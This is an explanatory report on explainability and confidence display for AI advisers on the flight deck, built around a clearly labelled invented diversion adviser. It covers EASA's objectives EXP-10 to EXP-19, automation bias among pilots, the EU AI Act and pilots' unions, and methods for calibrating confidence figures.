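# Operational explainability for AI in the cockpit: showing confidence and uncertainty, and training pilots for wrong advice

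## AI advice in the cockpit and the ways it can be wrong

Operational explainability is the understandable information that an AI-based system gives its user about how it produced an output. In a cockpit, the user is a pilot, who needs the information early enough to decide whether to act on the output. Engineers and accident investigators want a detailed explanation of the model's inner workings, which they can study on the ground. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) draws this distinction in its March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Its definition of explainability requires information that is understandable, reliable and relevant, at the right level of detail and at the right time.

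The need for explanations comes from how these systems are built. Engineers write the rules of a conventional flight computer and can trace an output back to a rule. Training a machine-learning model adjusts thousands or millions of internal parameters until the model's outputs fit a set of examples, and nobody can work out the reason for an output from those parameters in flight. An AI adviser recommends or ranks options and the pilot decides, so the pilot is responsible for the choice even though the reasons behind the advice may be hidden.

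### What the systems do and how far they have got

Visual landing guidance is the best documented case. Daedalean built a system that uses one forward-looking camera to guide light aircraft landing on hard runways in daylight and good visibility. EASA analysed it with the company in 2020, and the US Federal Aviation Administration reported on it in 2022. The software finds runways in the camera image, and the pilot selects one. During the final descent, the software computes how far the aircraft is to the side of the approach path and how far above or below it, much as a radio-based instrument landing system does. Every output comes with an uncertainty estimate and a validity flag.

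A simpler application is changing radio frequencies. Controllers tell crews by voice which frequency to use next, and crews sometimes mishear or mistype it. In EASA's example, speech recognition picks the new frequency out of the radio traffic and suggests it to the pilot, who accepts or amends it.

Diversion support helps pilots with the harder choice of where to land when the planned airport is closed, or when a fault or a sick passenger makes it unwise to continue. EASA cites an assistant that offers an optimised diversion as an example of AI that supports a pilot's decision. Assistants built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are further off. EASA included these models in its plans but left them for later editions of its guidance. The virtual co-pilot it gives as an example converses in natural language, but is more autonomous than an adviser.

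Landing guidance has gone through detailed study with two regulators, frequency suggestion is a worked use case, and diversion support and language-model assistants appear in EASA's papers as proposals. None of this shows that certified AI advisers are in service. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) placed assistance to aircrew among the applications "already being explored" and named no approved product. It listed language models among the emerging technologies due for discussion at a meeting the same month. In its 2023 AI roadmap, EASA said it was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements that a regulator writes for one project where the general rules do not cover a new feature. These projects do not show that any system has been certified, and EASA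 offers its published use cases as demonstrators for the guidance.

EASA also initially excludes machine-learning components from the two most demanding assurance levels, which aviation reserves for functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. This favours advice over control, since a pilot can reject bad advice before acting on it. But if an applicant rates bad diversion advice as a minor failure because the pilot will catch it, the safety case relies on the pilot's ability to do so.

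### Where the need for explanation begins

EASA sorts AI-based systems by what they do and by how much authority the human keeps.

| Level | What the AI-based system does | Authority of the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B, assistance | Helps the human to choose between options | Full |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts automatically under the human's direction | Full |
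| 2B, collaboration | Takes some decisions and actions under supervision | Partial |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts; the human steps in on an alert | Limited |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with no human involved | None |

The 2026 conference paper adds a Level 0 below these, for AI that processes information but has no direct contact with a user and no link to a decision. Guidance for Level 3 is newer still. EASA (2026) released it for comment in June, in a proposed third issue of the concept paper.

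Landing guidance belongs at Level 1A. It adds to what the pilot can see, and the pilot flies with it much as with older instruments, so EASA considers the existing rules for flight-deck design sufficient. Frequency suggestion belongs at Level 1B because the pilot now has a choice to make, even if the only options are to accept the proposal or to change it. At this level EASA sees a need for explanation: the pilot has to use the output to reach a decision, and that takes either human judgement or some agreement on how the system solved the problem. A deviation from the glide slope is a measurement that a pilot can compare with the view ahead, whereas a recommended airport is a conclusion, and checking it means knowing what went into it. (EASA's objectives for such explanations come in the next section.)

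The boundary between Level 1A and Level 1B concerns explanation. Systems at both levels need to produce an uncertainty for each output, as Daedalean's Level 1A system already does.

The upper boundary of Level 1B is less clear. Under EASA's criteria, a system reaches Level 2A if it automatically carries out a course of action, even one the pilot has chosen, but a note in the same guidance allows some automatic action at Level 1. A diversion tool that loads the new route once the pilot has picked an airport could therefore be classed as either 1B or 2A. EASA tells applicants in doubt to assume the higher level.

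### An invented diversion adviser

The system described here is invented. It serves as the worked example throughout, and its figures illustrate ideas and come from no real product.

The diversion adviser runs on the flight deck of a twin-engine airliner. It uses current and forecast weather, runway conditions, the fuel on board, and any faults the aircraft's own monitoring has detected. It ranks airports from highest to lowest confidence, with a confidence figure beside each, and puts the shorter flight first where two are equal. An airport is a correct recommendation if, when the aircraft arrives, the weather and wind are within the aircraft's landing limits, the runway is long enough in its condition at that time, and the reserve fuel is untouched. The adviser does not load a route or change course, so it remains at Level 1B.

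The adviser also has an operational design domain (ODD), the specified operating conditions for which its developers designed the AI component. EASA distinguishes the ODD from the operational domain of the whole system, which is broader and less detailed. Developers use the ODD to choose data for training and testing the model, and later compare it with the data the system receives in service.

For the diversion adviser, the ODD covers flights within Europe, weather reports less than an hour old, and at most one fault from a fixed list. It includes crosswinds of up to 40 knots on a dry or wet runway but only up to 20 knots on snow or ice, because the developers had few records of stronger winds in those conditions. EASA expects such dependencies, where the permitted range of one quantity varies with the value of another. A list of separate limits would miss them. For example, it would allow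 a 30-knot crosswind on an icy runway, a combination outside the adviser's domain, because each condition is inside the domain on its own.

### Reliability, confidence and uncertainty

Pilots and engineers use the terms reliability, output confidence and uncertainty loosely, and a display that mixes them up will mislead pilots. Reliability is how often a system is correct over many uses. Output confidence is the system's own estimate of how likely a particular output is to be correct. Uncertainty is the range of values or outcomes that remain possible given the information the system has.

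Suppose the developers run the diversion adviser through 1,000 test diversions whose outcomes they know. The top-ranked airport proves usable in 920 of them, so the adviser's reliability is 92%. In the 800 cases with settled weather, the adviser is right in 776, or 97%. In the 200 with changing weather, the adviser is right in 144, or 72%.

Tonight a front is approaching the top-ranked airport, and the adviser displays a confidence of 72%. A crew that knew only the adviser's overall reliability would overrate this recommendation by twenty percentage points. The only doubt about the airport is the crosswind on arrival, which could be anywhere from 12 to 32 knots. The aircraft's limit on the wet runway is 25 knots, and the adviser calculates a 72% chance that the crosswind will be at or below it. Unlike the percentage, the range lets the crew monitor the risk themselves, by asking for the latest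 wind and watching whether it is climbing towards 25 knots.

The figure of 72% also matches what happened in the 200 similar tests. Confidence figures are calibrated when they match how often the outputs are correct, so that 80% of outputs given 80% confidence are correct. Calibration alone does not make a figure useful. An adviser that gave 92% confidence to all 1,000 outputs would match the overall frequency perfectly but would not help tonight's crew.

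### How the advice fails

A confidence of 72% implies that 28 in every 100 such recommendations will turn out badly, so a single bad one doesn't show that the AI adviser is faulty. The faults that matter here are of other kinds and need different remedies.

The adviser can be wrong with high confidence. For example, it might rank an airport first at 96% based on a runway report that was accurate forty minutes ago, although heavy snow has fallen since. The report is recent enough to fall within the design domain, and nothing on the display prompts the pilots to check the recommendation.

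AI advice can also be right but shown with low confidence. For example, the system might show the nearest suitable airport at 55%, and the crew might reject it and fly for another half hour with a fault on board. Such a case rarely leads to an incident report because the longer flight usually ends safely. If airports shown at 55% turn out to be usable nine times in ten, the confidence figure is too low, even though the recommendations are good.

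The AI adviser may give no warning when conditions fall outside its design domain. For example, two hydraulic faults might occur together, a combination the developers excluded. The model will still compute a ranking, because a model of this type returns an output for any input in the right format, and the list on the screen will look the same as usual.

Sometimes the adviser fails by omission, which leaves the crew with no wrong statement to question. For example, the runway at the top-ranked airport may close after the crew have turned towards it, and the adviser neither revises the ranking nor raises an alert.

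Finally, a correct recommendation can come with a misleading explanation. For example, the adviser ranks airport B above airport A and cites better weather, but the actual reason is that a flap fault makes A's runway too short. When the crew then hear that the weather at A has cleared, they reasonably switch to A. They would have been safer with no explanation. Testing can easily miss this failure, because a test that scores only the recommended airport will count the output as a success.

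### What the pilot adds to the error

Each of these faults does harm only through how the crew respond. Automation bias is relying on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information oneself, and it leads to errors of commission and omission. In a commission error, the pilot follows wrong automated advice without checking it or despite evidence against it, as when a crew accept the 96% airport after hearing another aircraft report snow there. In an omission error, the pilot misses a problem because the automation did not report it, as with the closed runway. Underuse is also a danger, as with the 55% airport. EASA's 2026 paper lists both over-trust and under-trust among the difficulties that AI brings.

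Dependence on automation is an old concern in aviation. Britain's regulator, the CAA, reviewed earlier studies and incidents reported by crews of major aircraft types in 2002 and 2003, and interviewed airline training departments and other specialists. It found much evidence to support the concern, but called its report preliminary and wanted a survey of line pilots and a more refined search of the incident data. That evidence is about conventional automation, and much of the worry since has been about manual flying, the skill crews need when automatic systems fail. Pilots around the world enter airline service with very uneven levels of this skill. A diversion adviser would instead put at risk the crew's ability to compare airports themselves, and the older evidence doesn't show whether that ability would decay in the same way. Experiments that gave pilots wrong advice, reported in a later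 section, are more relevant to that question.

Interviews with pilots suggest how the habit works. For *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* (2021), Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed four experienced pilots for about an hour and a half each. Three were test pilots with a fighter background and one was a former airline pilot. One of the four said that he doesn't read the hydraulic pressure as a number but checks that it is in the green range, and that a warning would appear anyway if any value strayed from normal. This may be a sound way to work with today's alerts, but omission errors happen when pilots bring the same frame of mind to an AI adviser. A ranking of airports also has no green range to check against, unless the pilot has already formed an expectation of what the ranking should be.

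The same pilots most wanted reasons when a suggestion differed from their own view. One pointed out that a captain can talk to a young co-pilot to learn what to expect of him, and asked of an AI system, "How does it tell how good it is?" Four pilots are too few to represent the profession, and Zhang and colleagues found them less worried about trust than about AI failing to cope with complicated situations and so adding to their workload. Still, the co-pilot comparison illustrates trust calibration well, which means matching one's trust in a system to what the system can do in the case at hand. Trust calibration differs from calibration of the confidence figure, which is a property of the adviser alone. Even when the figure is accurate, the pilot may ignore it or rely on it too heavily.

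EASA lists building the user's trust among the purposes of operational explanations, but that would be the wrong goal on its own. It also notes that an explanation warning of a malfunction will not increase trust. For the crew with two hydraulic faults, an explanation that lowered their trust in the ranking would have been useful.

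## What regulators ask an applicant to show

EASA's concept paper sets ten objectives for operational explainability, numbered EXP-10 to EXP-19. EASA offers them as design principles for Level 1B and above, and addresses them to the applicant, the organisation seeking approval for a system. For the diversion adviser, the applicant might be the aircraft manufacturer or an equipment supplier. Either would already be familiar with part of the work, because the objectives build on existing rules for flight-deck design.

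### What the flight-deck rules already demand

The main rule is CS 25.1302, part of EASA's certification specifications for large aeroplanes. EASA describes its purpose as preventing crew errors that the design makes more likely. It requires controls and information that suit pilots' tasks, and equipment that behaves predictably. Because pilots will make mistakes even with well-designed equipment, the design must also help them manage those mistakes before they affect safety. EASA considers the rule a valid starting point for Level 1 AI.

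Predictable behaviour is harder to achieve with a learned ranking than with a fuel gauge. If two airports are rated 81% and 80%, small changes in the forecast wind could swap them several times in ten minutes. Each ranking might be correct, but the crew would struggle to use the list. The applicant could keep the order fixed until the lower-ranked airport leads by a set margin, but would then have to explain to pilots why the top airport sometimes has a slightly lower figure.

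The guidance accompanying CS 25.1302 treats the probability of a crew error as unpredictable. An applicant would therefore find it hard to defend a safety case claiming that pilots will catch 99% of the adviser's bad recommendations, and would do better to show how the design helps pilots catch them.

### The ten objectives

A means of compliance is a method an applicant can use to show that it has met a requirement. EASA gives "anticipated" means for six of the ten objectives.

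| Objective | What the applicant should do | Anticipated means of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Work out the need for explanation of each output that matters to the user's task | None |
| EXP-11 | Present explanations clearly and unambiguously | Yes |
| EXP-12 | Define explanations that let the user judge whether a decision or action is appropriate | Yes |
| EXP-13 | Set the level of detail to suit the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the general trust in the system | Yes |
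| EXP-14 | Let the user adjust the level of detail, if the system can be customised | Yes |
| EXP-15 | Set the time at which explanations become available | Yes, shared with EXP-16 |
| EXP-16 | Let the user ask for an explanation or for more detail | Yes, shared with EXP-15 |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that the explanation of each relevant output is valid | None |
| EXP-18 | Include procedures for the outputs of domain and confidence monitoring in training and instructions | None |
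| EXP-19 | Inform the user of unsafe operating conditions in time for corrective action | None |

Even where EASA suggests a means of compliance, it mostly describes what a good explanation is like and leaves the applicant to devise the test. The tests proposed below for the diversion adviser are therefore examples, and an applicant would have to agree on its own tests with the regulator.

### What to explain, and in how much detail

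For EXP-10, human-factors specialists and airline pilots could review the adviser's outputs together and record which decision each one informs, what the pilot can check by other means, and what harm follows if the pilot misjudges it. The flight time to an airport needs no new explanation, since pilots already get it from the flight management computer. The ranking does need one, and an airport's absence from the list can too, because a crew who expect to see the nearest airport will want to know whether the adviser rejected it or never considered it. A team that worked only from a picture of the screen would overlook the need to explain a missing airport.

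Under EXP-11, which covers clarity, EASA wants users to perceive an explanation correctly, understand it in the context of their task and be able to act on it. Suppose the adviser shows "runway too short" beside an airport with a 2,400-metre runway. Some pilots may take this for a database error, when in fact a flap fault and a wet surface have lengthened the landing distance to 2,600 metres. The applicant could show such messages to pilots who had no part in the design, ask each what the message means and what they would do next, and report every misreading along with the change that fixed it.

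An explanation can be perfectly clear and still be of no help in judging the advice, which is the subject of EXP-12. EASA suggests six kinds of content, and they translate readily to the adviser:

- the goal, which is the best chance of a usable airport and not the lowest cost
- the assumptions and context behind the model's training, such as the small number of records of strong wind on icy runways
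- the reasoning, including the weight that each factor carried
- the circumstances that the adviser took into account, for example the flap fault
- any trade-off, such as ten more minutes of flight in return for better weather
- the sources of the data

On sources, EASA gives the example of two pilots who assess the weather from different data, so each needs to know which source the other is using. The same problem would arise if the AI adviser used a newer weather report than the one the crew had printed.

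Evidence for EXP-12 should show that the explanation leads crews to accept more of the good advice and less of the bad. An applicant can test this by comparing crews who see only the ranking with crews who also see the explanation, and by including some wrong rankings. Suppose the explanation raises acceptance of correct rankings from 80% to 90%, but also raises acceptance of wrong ones from 40% to 60%. It has then made pilots easier to persuade but no better at judging the rankings. Pilots might still rate it as helpful in a questionnaire, so their ratings are weaker evidence than the comparison.

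EASA calls the amount of detail in an explanation its level of abstraction. A long explanation takes time and attention to absorb, but a very short one may leave the pilot unable to follow the reasoning. A crew with smoke in the cabin may only be able to use "A: runway too short with flap fault", while a crew with two hours of fuel and a closed destination can compare factors airport by airport. For EXP-13, the applicant could time crews in both situations and show that they have read and understood the explanation before they have to choose.

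EASA observes that users who trust a system might accept less detail, while users with low trust might ask for more. This is a plausible description of what people want, but designing explanations around it would give the least information to pilots who rely too heavily on the adviser and most need a reason to doubt it. An applicant should be able to show that even the shortest explanation contains whatever would reveal a bad recommendation.

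EXP-14 applies only if the system offers customisation. The designer can fix a default, the pilot can choose a setting in advance, or the system can adapt the level of detail to the situation within limits set at the design stage. The applicant would need to show that no setting hides information that pilots need for safety. On a flight deck with two pilots, the applicant would also have to decide whose preference applies to a shared screen. Automatic adaptation adds another problem because the display would probably change just when the workload rose and the pilots had least time to notice what had been removed.

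### Before the flight and during it

For EXP-15 and EXP-16, EASA separates the explanation users receive before operation from what they receive during it. It calls the first latent explainability, meaning the knowledge of the system that users gain in training and later use to work out why it behaved as it did. For example, a pilot who has learned that the adviser gives great weight to crosswind on snow can understand a sudden reordering in winter without reading an explanation. Users may also need to know before the flight how their own airline has customised the system, for example if it has set the adviser to prefer airports with a maintenance base.

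The applicant could test pilots' latent knowledge after the course by showing each pilot a ranking of airports and asking how it should change if the wind at the top-ranked airport rose by ten knots, or if a second fault appeared. Pilots who can recite the design domain but can't predict such changes would get little help from that knowledge in flight.

Pilots' knowledge of the system can also go out of date. The proposed rules would bar certified systems from learning in service, according to EASA's statements in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a training trade press article. Developers would train the model offline and introduce each new version through a controlled change. A new version might weigh crosswind differently, and a pilot who trained on the old one would then be confident in a wrong explanation of the new rankings. After each update, the applicant should check whether pilots'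 predictions still hold and, if they don't, tell crews what has changed.

EASA's advice on when to give explanations during operation mostly concerns systems that act. For example, a system should notify the crew before it lowers the undercarriage, because lowering it affects the aircraft's performance. The diversion adviser takes no action, so its explanation needs to come before the pilot commits to an airport. An applicant could record simulated diversions, note when crews commit, and show that the explanation was on the screen early enough to affect their decision. For EXP-16, the applicant could count the steps and seconds a pilot needs to reach further detail while flying.

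EASA also lists cases in which an explanation can come afterwards, including time-critical situations, where it sees no need for or benefit from an explanation in real time. That is reasonable for a system that has already acted. But if the system is recommending an airport, the crew would have to accept or reject it using only what they already know, when a mistake is hardest to undo. A short reason prepared in advance seems better than none.

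### Whether the explanation is true

Under EXP-17, which is one sentence long, the applicant should ensure that the specified explanation is valid for each output relevant to the task. This covers the failure in which the adviser ranks airport B above airport A because of a flap fault but gives the weather as the reason. EASA adds only that the methods engineers use to explain a model during development may help meet some of the operational objectives.

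An applicant can check validity by changing the inputs and running the model again. The applicant clears the weather at A and changes nothing else. If B still ranks first, the weather did not decide the ranking and the explanation is invalid. The applicant then removes the flap fault. If A moves up, the explanation should have cited the fault. Repeating this check over several hundred test diversions gives the proportion of explanations that pass.

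Changing one factor at a time can mislead. Suppose fog and the flap fault would each be enough to rule out A. Removing either one leaves A ruled out by the other, so neither appears to matter. The applicant therefore has to vary factors in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of factors. The applicant would probably have to concentrate on combinations that occur in practice and say which ones it left out.

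EXP-17 also covers only the explanation the applicant has specified, not the one a pilot builds from training. When time is short, the crew may rely more on the one built from training.

### Monitoring, procedures and warnings

EASA expects the system to monitor during operation whether its inputs remain within acceptable limits and whether confidence in its output is at the expected level. EXP-18 and EXP-19 concern what happens after these checks. Under EXP-18, training and instructions should include procedures for handling the possible results.

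The simplest evidence is a table that links every monitoring output to a procedure and a training exercise. Besides "outside the design domain" and "low confidence", the table needs rows for a monitor that has failed and for one that cannot produce a result, perhaps because a weather report is missing. An empty cell means that pilots could receive a message without instructions for handling it. Airlines and training organisations carry out the training, so the applicant's evidence will depend partly on what they agree to do.

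The wording of EXP-19 closely follows CS 25.1309(c), which requires designers of systems for large aeroplanes to give the crew information about unsafe system operating conditions so that they can take corrective action in time. EXP-19 applies the same duty to the AI-based system and its user. CS 25.1309(c) also requires a design that minimises crew errors which could create further hazards. The other human-factors rules cover that point instead of EXP-19.

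The similar wording can hide a difference in what the applicant has to detect. An unsafe condition in a hydraulic system is usually a failure, such as lost pressure, and a sensor can measure it. The diversion adviser can be unsafe to use while every computer and sensor works perfectly, as when two hydraulic faults put the aircraft outside the design domain. An applicant who carried over the usual list of equipment failures would miss this case. Evidence for EXP-19 should include simulated flights that leave the domain with all equipment healthy, and should show that the warning came before the crew committed to an airport. (The form of the warning is a matter for the display.)

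Even a full set of such tests leaves a gap, because neither monitor would react to the airport shown at 96% based on an outdated runway report. The adviser could satisfy EXP-19 for everything its monitors detect and still give a crew bad advice without warning.

### What the text leaves open

EASA does not say whether confidence should appear as a percentage, a word or a colour, or whether the pilot must see a figure at all. It sets no minimum confidence level for the adviser to make a recommendation. It also does not say what proportion of explanations must be valid, how many pilots an applicant should test, or what pilots must be able to do at the end of training. One supplier could display every percentage, another could show only airports above 70% and no figures, and both could claim to meet the objectives.

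Some of this is deliberate. EASA describes the paper as a set of usable objectives rather than definitive or detailed guidance, and it planned to draw on research, certification projects and industry standards to complete the means of compliance. A fixed threshold would also make little sense for systems as different as one that suggests frequencies and one that advises on diversions. The drawback is that applicants and the regulator's specialists have to settle the details project by project, and an applicant cannot know in advance how much evidence will be enough.

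EASA's September 2026 conference paper suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants, including what the system should not be used for and whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. The second question is hard to answer for the diversion adviser. EASA adds that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, so the applicant can't answer it just by saying that the captain always decides.

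### From guidance to rules

The concept paper is guidance, and EASA does not guarantee approval to an applicant who meets all its objectives. The agency applies the paper to single projects through special conditions, and is also turning it into general rules under task RMT.0742. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for the task, bases the work on Issue 02 of the concept paper, the 2024 edition that contains EXP-10 to EXP-19. EASA intends to amend the regulations on initial airworthiness, air operations and aircrew, among many others. This breadth matters for EXP-18 because the manufacturer, the airline and the training organisation are subject to different regulations.

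EASA published the task's first product, a notice of proposed amendment (NPA 2025-07), on 10 November 2025. It proposes what EASA calls detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. The consultation was to last three months, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, and a second notice was due in 2026 to incorporate the general framework into the regulations for each part of aviation. EASA told Halldale that the proposals address uncertain outcomes and behaviour outside the intended domain, and that explainability should help operators understand a system's limits and intervene safely. EASA's list of recent work in September 2026 included the 2025 notice, but no second notice or decision adopting the specifications.

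EASA is also revising the concept paper. It took comments on Proposed Issue 03 until 12 August 2026 and described it as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. Besides advanced automation, the draft covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, reports that the draft remains non-binding and still distinguishes explanations for users from those for developers. It adds that large language models are now in scope, under strict limits on criticality, and that a system shown to make operations safer overall could qualify for a one-level reduction in its assurance requirements. A personal blog is a weak source for a regulator's text, and the post does not cover the individual objectives. An applicant who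 plans around the 2024 wording of EXP-10 to EXP-19 should compare it with both proposals before finalising a test programme.

### How the EU AI Act reaches the cockpit

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. These apply to aircraft equipment indirectly, through aviation law. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that lawmakers must take the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act into account when they write detailed aviation rules for AI safety components. Because the requirements only have to be taken into account, EASA and the European Commission have room to adapt them, and equipment suppliers will have to comply with them in whatever form RMT.0742 gives them.

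Two articles in that section concern explanations directly. Article 13, on transparency, requires that deployers be able to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately, and that they receive instructions covering its performance and limits. For the diversion adviser, the deployer would ordinarily be the airline. Article 14, on human oversight, is more directly relevant to the pilot. It requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and decide not to follow it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions particularly for systems that give recommendations.

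None of EXP-10 to EXP-19 mentions automation bias or over-reliance. An applicant could satisfy the wording of all ten without measuring how often pilots follow bad advice. EASA appears to be moving over-reliance from its ethics assessment to its human-factors material, which is a more suitable place. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, shows this move and relates the agency's ethics objectives to the Act's articles on transparency and oversight. If the final rules make the same change, experiments that give pilots wrong advice would become a natural part of the evidence.

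### The FAA and the industry standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles and plans, but has no list of explanation objectives comparable to EASA's. It favours working within existing certification rules and introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. It distinguishes learned AI, which developers stop changing before it enters service, from learning AI, which continues to change. It also warns against treating AI as a person, whereas EASA uses the term human-AI teaming for its Level 2. This difference has little effect on an adviser at Level 1B. Section 25.1302 of the American rules for large aeroplanes has the same purpose as its European counterpart, so an applicant in the US or Europe would start with clarity, predictability and recovery from error.

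A shared industry standard could bring the two closer. EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States are developing it through a joint working group, as ED-324 and ARP6983. In 2024, EASA counted on this work to help complete its means of compliance, and Waller still listed the group among EASA's partners after NPA 2025-07 came out. The standard covers the process for developing and approving products that contain machine learning. It would help an applicant show that the diversion adviser's model is sound, but the applicant would still need evidence from pilots that they can use the explanations.

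### What the pilots' associations want

In December 2025, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) published a joint position, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, that is more definite than EASA's objectives about what a system should display. The associations ask that an AI system present only options, never a fixed outcome, and that pilots can see how the system selected the options and its confidence in each. The diversion adviser would largely comply if it showed a valid explanation beside each percentage. Frequency suggestion would fit less well because it proposes a single frequency, although the pilot can amend it.

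The associations also reject "black box" systems whose processing nobody can understand or trace. Read strictly, this would exclude many neural networks, including ones that EASA's framework aims to make approvable through testing, monitoring and explanations suited to the user. Whether the two positions conflict depends on how much tracing the associations expect. Investigators could use a record of the inputs, the ranking and the reasons shown to reconstruct what the crew saw, which ECA and IFALPA also demand. The record would not show why the model's parameters produced that ranking.

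The pilots are more cautious about trust than EASA. They say it is inappropriate to foster trust as a branding exercise, and want it to follow from certification, understanding and training, with pilots challenging outputs where necessary. They also warn that if the division of responsibility between pilot and system becomes unclear, people may act to shift liability instead of choosing the best outcome. EXP-10 to EXP-19 do not address this danger. A captain who doubts the top-ranked airport might choose it anyway to avoid having to tell an investigator why she rejected a recommendation shown at 96%. A better explanation from the system would not remove that pressure, and could increase it by making her refusal harder to justify.

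EASA suggests that airlines use flight data monitoring, the routine analysis of recorded flights, to evaluate how crews use an AI system. The records could show how often pilots follow the system's advice and whether they look at its reasons first. The pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA accept flight data monitoring for safety purposes, but want collective consent before anyone uses the data to train, refine or validate AI systems. An applicant that hopes to use data from service to improve its explanations will need an agreement with the pilots as well as the regulator's approval.

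## Producing a confidence figure that can be relied on

The diversion adviser shows a percentage beside each airport. Its neural network computes scores rather than success rates, so the developers have to convert the scores into percentages that match how often the advice is right.

### What a raw score measures

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) discusses a system that uses a camera to watch for other aircraft. It sorts what it finds into fixed-wing aircraft, rotorcraft and background. Suppose its network gives these options raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. A function called softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives 67%, 24% and 9%. These look like probabilities because they add up to 100%, but the division would make any three scores do that, including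 the scores for a bird or a smear on the lens.

Training tends to push the top percentage too high. The usual method keeps enlarging the scores even after the right answer ranks first, because raising its share still counts as an improvement. Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 raises the top share from 67% to 87%, although the network is no better at telling aircraft apart. Cima and colleagues note that researchers found neural networks mostly well calibrated in 2005, but by 2017 this no longer held for larger networks and newer training methods.

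The diversion adviser judges each airport separately, so its percentages need not add up to 100%. It uses the single-option version of the function, 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the score. A score of 2.2 gives 90%, whether or not nine in ten airports with that score turn out to be usable.

Raw confidence scores can be good enough for ranking candidates. The landing pipeline in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) selects the runway candidate with the highest raw score above a threshold, and picking the best candidate only requires the scores to be in the right order. But a pilot who reads 90% and turns towards the airport needs advice shown at 90% confidence to be correct about 90% of the time.

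### Noisy data and missing knowledge

Researchers call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. Cima and colleagues show a helicopter that fills one pixel of a 12-megapixel image, and no amount of training would recover detail the camera did not capture. Gusts have a similar effect for the diversion adviser, since two evenings with identical forecasts can end with different crosswinds.

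Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as when the adviser has few records of strong wind on icy runways. The developers can reduce it by collecting more winter records, but these would not reduce the uncertainty caused by gusts.

A network can learn to estimate the noise in its training data. If forecasts in that data are less accurate near a weather front, the network can learn to give a wider range there. But it can't learn from the data how large its errors will be in conditions the data doesn't include. For this reason, Cima and colleagues say that learning to predict uncertainty only makes sense for inputs like those in the training data. Recognising unfamiliar inputs requires a separate monitor.

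### Checking 1,000 past outputs

Suppose the developers compare 1,000 past outputs from an early version of the diversion adviser with what happened. Suppose also that this version gave only three different confidence figures, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Stated confidence | Outputs | Correct | Observed rate | Error in the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 160 | 80% | 10 points too high |
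| 70% | 300 | 210 | 70% | None |
| 60% | 500 | 325 | 65% | 5 points too low |

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses such a table into one number. It takes the gap between the observed rate and the stated confidence in each group, ignores its sign, and weights it by the group's share of all outputs:

ECE = Σ (n ÷ N) × |observed rate − stated confidence|

Here n is the number of outputs in a group, N is the total, and Σ means adding up the groups. For the table above:

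ECE = 0.2 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.3 × |0.70 − 0.70| + 0.5 × |0.65 − 0.60| = 0.020 + 0 + 0.025 = 0.045

The average error of 4.5 points understates the problem in the 90% group, where crews are most likely to act without further checks. In that group, 40 of the 200 airports proved unusable, but a crew who believed the figure would have expected 20. Yet the 90% group adds less to the ECE than the 60% group, where the adviser was right more often than stated. Underrating good airports does some harm, but finding twice as many unusable airports as expected is worse. The developers could cut the ECE to 0.020 by correcting only the 60% group, without reducing the dangerous error at 90%.

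Comparing overall averages is even less useful. The average stated confidence (69%) is close to the adviser's accuracy (69.5%) only because the errors at the two ends of the confidence scale nearly cancel out.

An assessor should therefore ask for the whole table, including the direction of each gap and the number of outputs behind it. If the true rate were 90%, a result as poor as 160 out of 200 would almost never occur by chance. A result of 16 out of 20 or worse would occur about 13% of the time, so a group that small could not show whether the figure was wrong. A real adviser would give many different percentages, so the developers would have to group them into ranges. A range from 80% to 100% could combine figures that are too low near 80% with figures that are too high near 100%, and show no gap.

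### Rescaling the scores

Temperature scaling is a common way to correct the percentages. The developers divide every score by the same number, the temperature, before converting it to a percentage. Using cases kept out of training, they choose the temperature that makes the recorded outcomes most probable, then fix it and test the new figures on further cases. A temperature above 1 moves every figure towards 50%. The method doesn't change the order of the airports, so it can't correct a bad ranking.

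For the 1,000 outputs above, the best temperature is about 1.25. It lowers the 90% confidence figure to 85%, which halves the gap between that figure and the observed rate. It also lowers 70% to 66% and 60% to 58%, which moves both further from their observed rates. The ECE rises from 0.045 to 0.056. The early adviser was overconfident when its confidence was high and underconfident when it was lower, and a single temperature can't correct both.

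Platt scaling, which Cima and colleagues describe as simple but effective, multiplies the score by one number and adds another. Multiplying by 0.42 and adding 0.46 changes the confidence figures to 80%, 69% and 65%, very close to the observed rates. But two adjustable numbers will often fit three groups closely, so the developers would still need new cases to show that the correction works.

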